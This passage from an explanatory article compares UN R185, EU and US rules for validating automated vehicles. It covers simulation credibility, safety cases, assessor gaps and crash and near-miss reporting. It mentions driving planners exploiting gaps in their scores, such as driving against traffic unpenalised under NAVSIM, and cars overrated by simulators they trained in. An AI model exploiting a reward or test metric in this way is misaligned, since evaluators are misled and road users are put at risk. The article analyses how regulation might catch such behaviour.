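Carmakers call the credibility rules too prescriptive and researchers call them too general, and both complaints could apply to the same text, since a rule can specify the paperwork in detail and leave open how accurate the simulator must be. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers in the United States, supported adopting the UN's global rules but called the draft's simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive", objecting in particular to documenting the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the draft sets no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the European Union's earlier credibility rules as general and qualitative.

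### Europe and the United States

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has a part on assessing the credibility of simulation tools and lists situations to test, such as another car cutting in or an obstacle that appears when the car ahead changes lane. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

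The United States helped write the UN rules but isn't bound to apply them. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, and that a country gives written notice if it concludes that it can't. Sidley thought the US would almost certainly not copy the text into its own law. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027 on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases and validation.

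| | UN R185 | EU 2022/1426 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | In force | Voluntary guidance under revision |
| Before sale | An authority approves the vehicle | An authority approves the vehicle | The manufacturer certifies that it meets federal standards |
| Credibility of simulation tools | Required | Required | No equivalent federal rule |

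Some of the UN text is hard to adopt in the US because federal vehicle standards have to be objective and measurable. The UN rules require a car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and the Alliance points out that nobody has defined how to measure this. Consumer Reports (2026), which wants stricter oversight than the manufacturers do, makes the same criticism.

### Behaviour that nobody scored

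NAVSIM's original score did not account for driving direction, so a planner could drive against traffic without losing points. The draft UN rules would give an assessor a reason to look for this failure, because they require the car to "comply with traffic rules". This requirement applies even to traffic rules that the manufacturer's reward function or test score leaves out.

The rules could more easily miss behaviour that is worse but legal. Foretellix, which sells testing software and so has an interest in strict rules, quotes several paragraphs of R185 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. They require the safety case to explain the manufacturer's "methodology, metrics, and targets" for covering the conditions in which the car will drive. If the manufacturer takes its test metrics from its reward function, anything missing from the reward will also be missing from the tests. An outside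 assessor might notice the omission, but would have to think of the behaviour first.

Regulations can also have gaps. In May 2026, experts considered a proposal to count animals as road users but postponed the decision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects. A British paper from September 2026 found requirements in R185 with no matching instruction for assessors, and instructions with no matching requirement. A manufacturer may therefore have to meet a requirement that no assessor is specifically told to check.

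### A penalty that never applies

The walking robots almost never fell in Singh's rebuilt simulators, so a penalty for falling would have had almost no effect on their training. A driving simulator could have a similar gap if its sensors never failed or its roads never iced over. Credibility tests on dry roads could show an excellent match between simulated and real driving and still miss the gap.

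R185 makes such a gap easier to see. According to Foretellix, manufacturers must describe how they find scenarios for normal driving, for critical situations that need prompt action, and for failures such as a broken sensor. Assessors then consider whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough. A manufacturer whose simulator can't produce a sensor failure would have to test that failure another way or justify leaving it out.

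These testing requirements would reveal that an event was missing from training only through the car's behaviour. Suppose a car's training never included ice. If the manufacturer tests the car on an icy track and it slides, the fault is plain even though nobody has examined the reward. The tests would miss this fault if no scenario included ice. The draft limits the duty to "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and the Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough.

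### Gains that depend on how the car carries out a plan

Three driving planners improved when one program turned their plans into motion and got worse when another did. Physical tests give some protection against this, because a car on a track has to use its real steering, brakes and controller. Under R185, assessors also judge the manufacturer's tests for "coverage, consistency, and relevance". If a planner did well in simulation and badly on the track, they would have an obvious reason to question the tests' consistency.

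The protection is weaker if engineers validate each part of the simulator separately. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* reviews five credibility frameworks, including the EU's, and finds that all are designed for single models, not for several models working together. In the planner experiment, the problem came from combining replanning with the way the simulator moved the car, so accurate models of the road and traffic would not have revealed it.

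The problem could become more common if suppliers sell one driving system to several carmakers. British officials have begun to consider whether authorities could approve such a system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating assessments for every model, but each model would have its own brakes, steering and controller. One drawback the officials list is that the requirements would be difficult to divide between the system and the vehicle. Their suggestions include validating the system in actual vehicles.

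The authority's own tests may not be fully independent of the simulator either. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of the rules that would allow these confirmatory tests to be virtual, as long as they stay within the simulation tool's scope and capability. If an authority used the manufacturer's simulator, it could choose new scenarios, but its tests would repeat any error in how the simulator models the car's motion.

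### Did the car train in the simulator that tests it?

Like the robot simulators described earlier, a driving simulator could match reality in most comparisons and still overrate a car trained in it. An assessor would therefore want to know whether the manufacturer used the test simulator to train the car, to select the final version, or for neither.

None of the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes requires this information, and Sidley's summary of the draft doesn't mention it. An assessor could still ask for it, because the relevance of the tests is one of the stated criteria and a simulator's use in training clearly affects how relevant its results are. But an assessor who doesn't know about the problem may accept a good match with physical tests without asking.

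Further work on the rules could address this question explicitly. In October 2026, the Netherlands presented a proposal for an AI management system that would cover training data, model development, validation and later changes. A record of which simulators a company used for training would fit in that system. However, the proposal also aims to avoid requiring a new approval each time a model changes. If the change comes from more training in the test simulator, the earlier comparison with physical tests may no longer apply. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend working out which claims need new paired measurements after a change, instead of repeating every test or none.

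Japan has asked for separate work on end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. It warns in its paper that the decisions of such systems are hard to trace and their accidents hard to explain. An assessor would have even less chance of finding a reward fault by inspecting the software, and would depend more on seeing the car in situations that expose the fault.

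### Who checks the safety case?

Consumer Reports supports safety cases but warns that, without independent evaluation, one could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides that its car is safe enough. It wants NHTSA or outside experts to verify the claims. The manufacturers prefer review by a separate team inside the company, partly to protect trade secrets. They also argue that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for.

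An internal team may understand the simulator better than an outsider. But it may also share the assumptions of the engineers who wrote the reward, and so miss what they omitted. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety". The evidence for his claim will depend partly on how well the assessors are trained and what they can inspect.

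### What shows up on the road

The FIA, the international motoring federation, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are not "the definitive validation of this technology" and that the true test will come from operation. The UN rules provide for reports of serious events and longer-term trends. The Alliance mentions two of the draft's thresholds, an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow.

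Crashes are too rare to be the only warning, so regulators are also studying near misses. The European Commission presented tests of two simple indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These indicators could reveal that a car follows too closely before it hits anyone, but they would not detect the fault in a car that scores well on both and stops for no reason at a junction.

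A good crash record can also omit important information. In a hypothetical example, a fleet of driverless taxis covers 400 million kilometres and has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The same taxis meet a road closed for construction once per million kilometres, or 400 times in all, and drive into the closed stretch half the time. They hit nothing, so none of these 200 events appears in a count of crashes. A regulator could still have good reason to keep the cars off such roads, but might learn of the problem only if the company had to report more than collisions.

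Even a full report of these events wouldn't show that the reward function was at fault, because an outdated map, a perception error or a badly written rule about road closures could produce the same behaviour.

Monitoring also requires data on miles driven. CTV News cites an estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. If the number of crashes doubled as well, the cars might be no more dangerous than before. Consumer Reports therefore wants companies to report the miles their systems drive, along with details such as whether a car had left its approved conditions or a remote operator was helping. NHTSA, however, has asked to renew its crash-reporting scheme for three years with requirements it describes as streamlined and focused on safety-critical information. Narrower reports may be easier to complete and analyse, but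 they could leave out events with no collision or injury, such as a car driving into a closed road.
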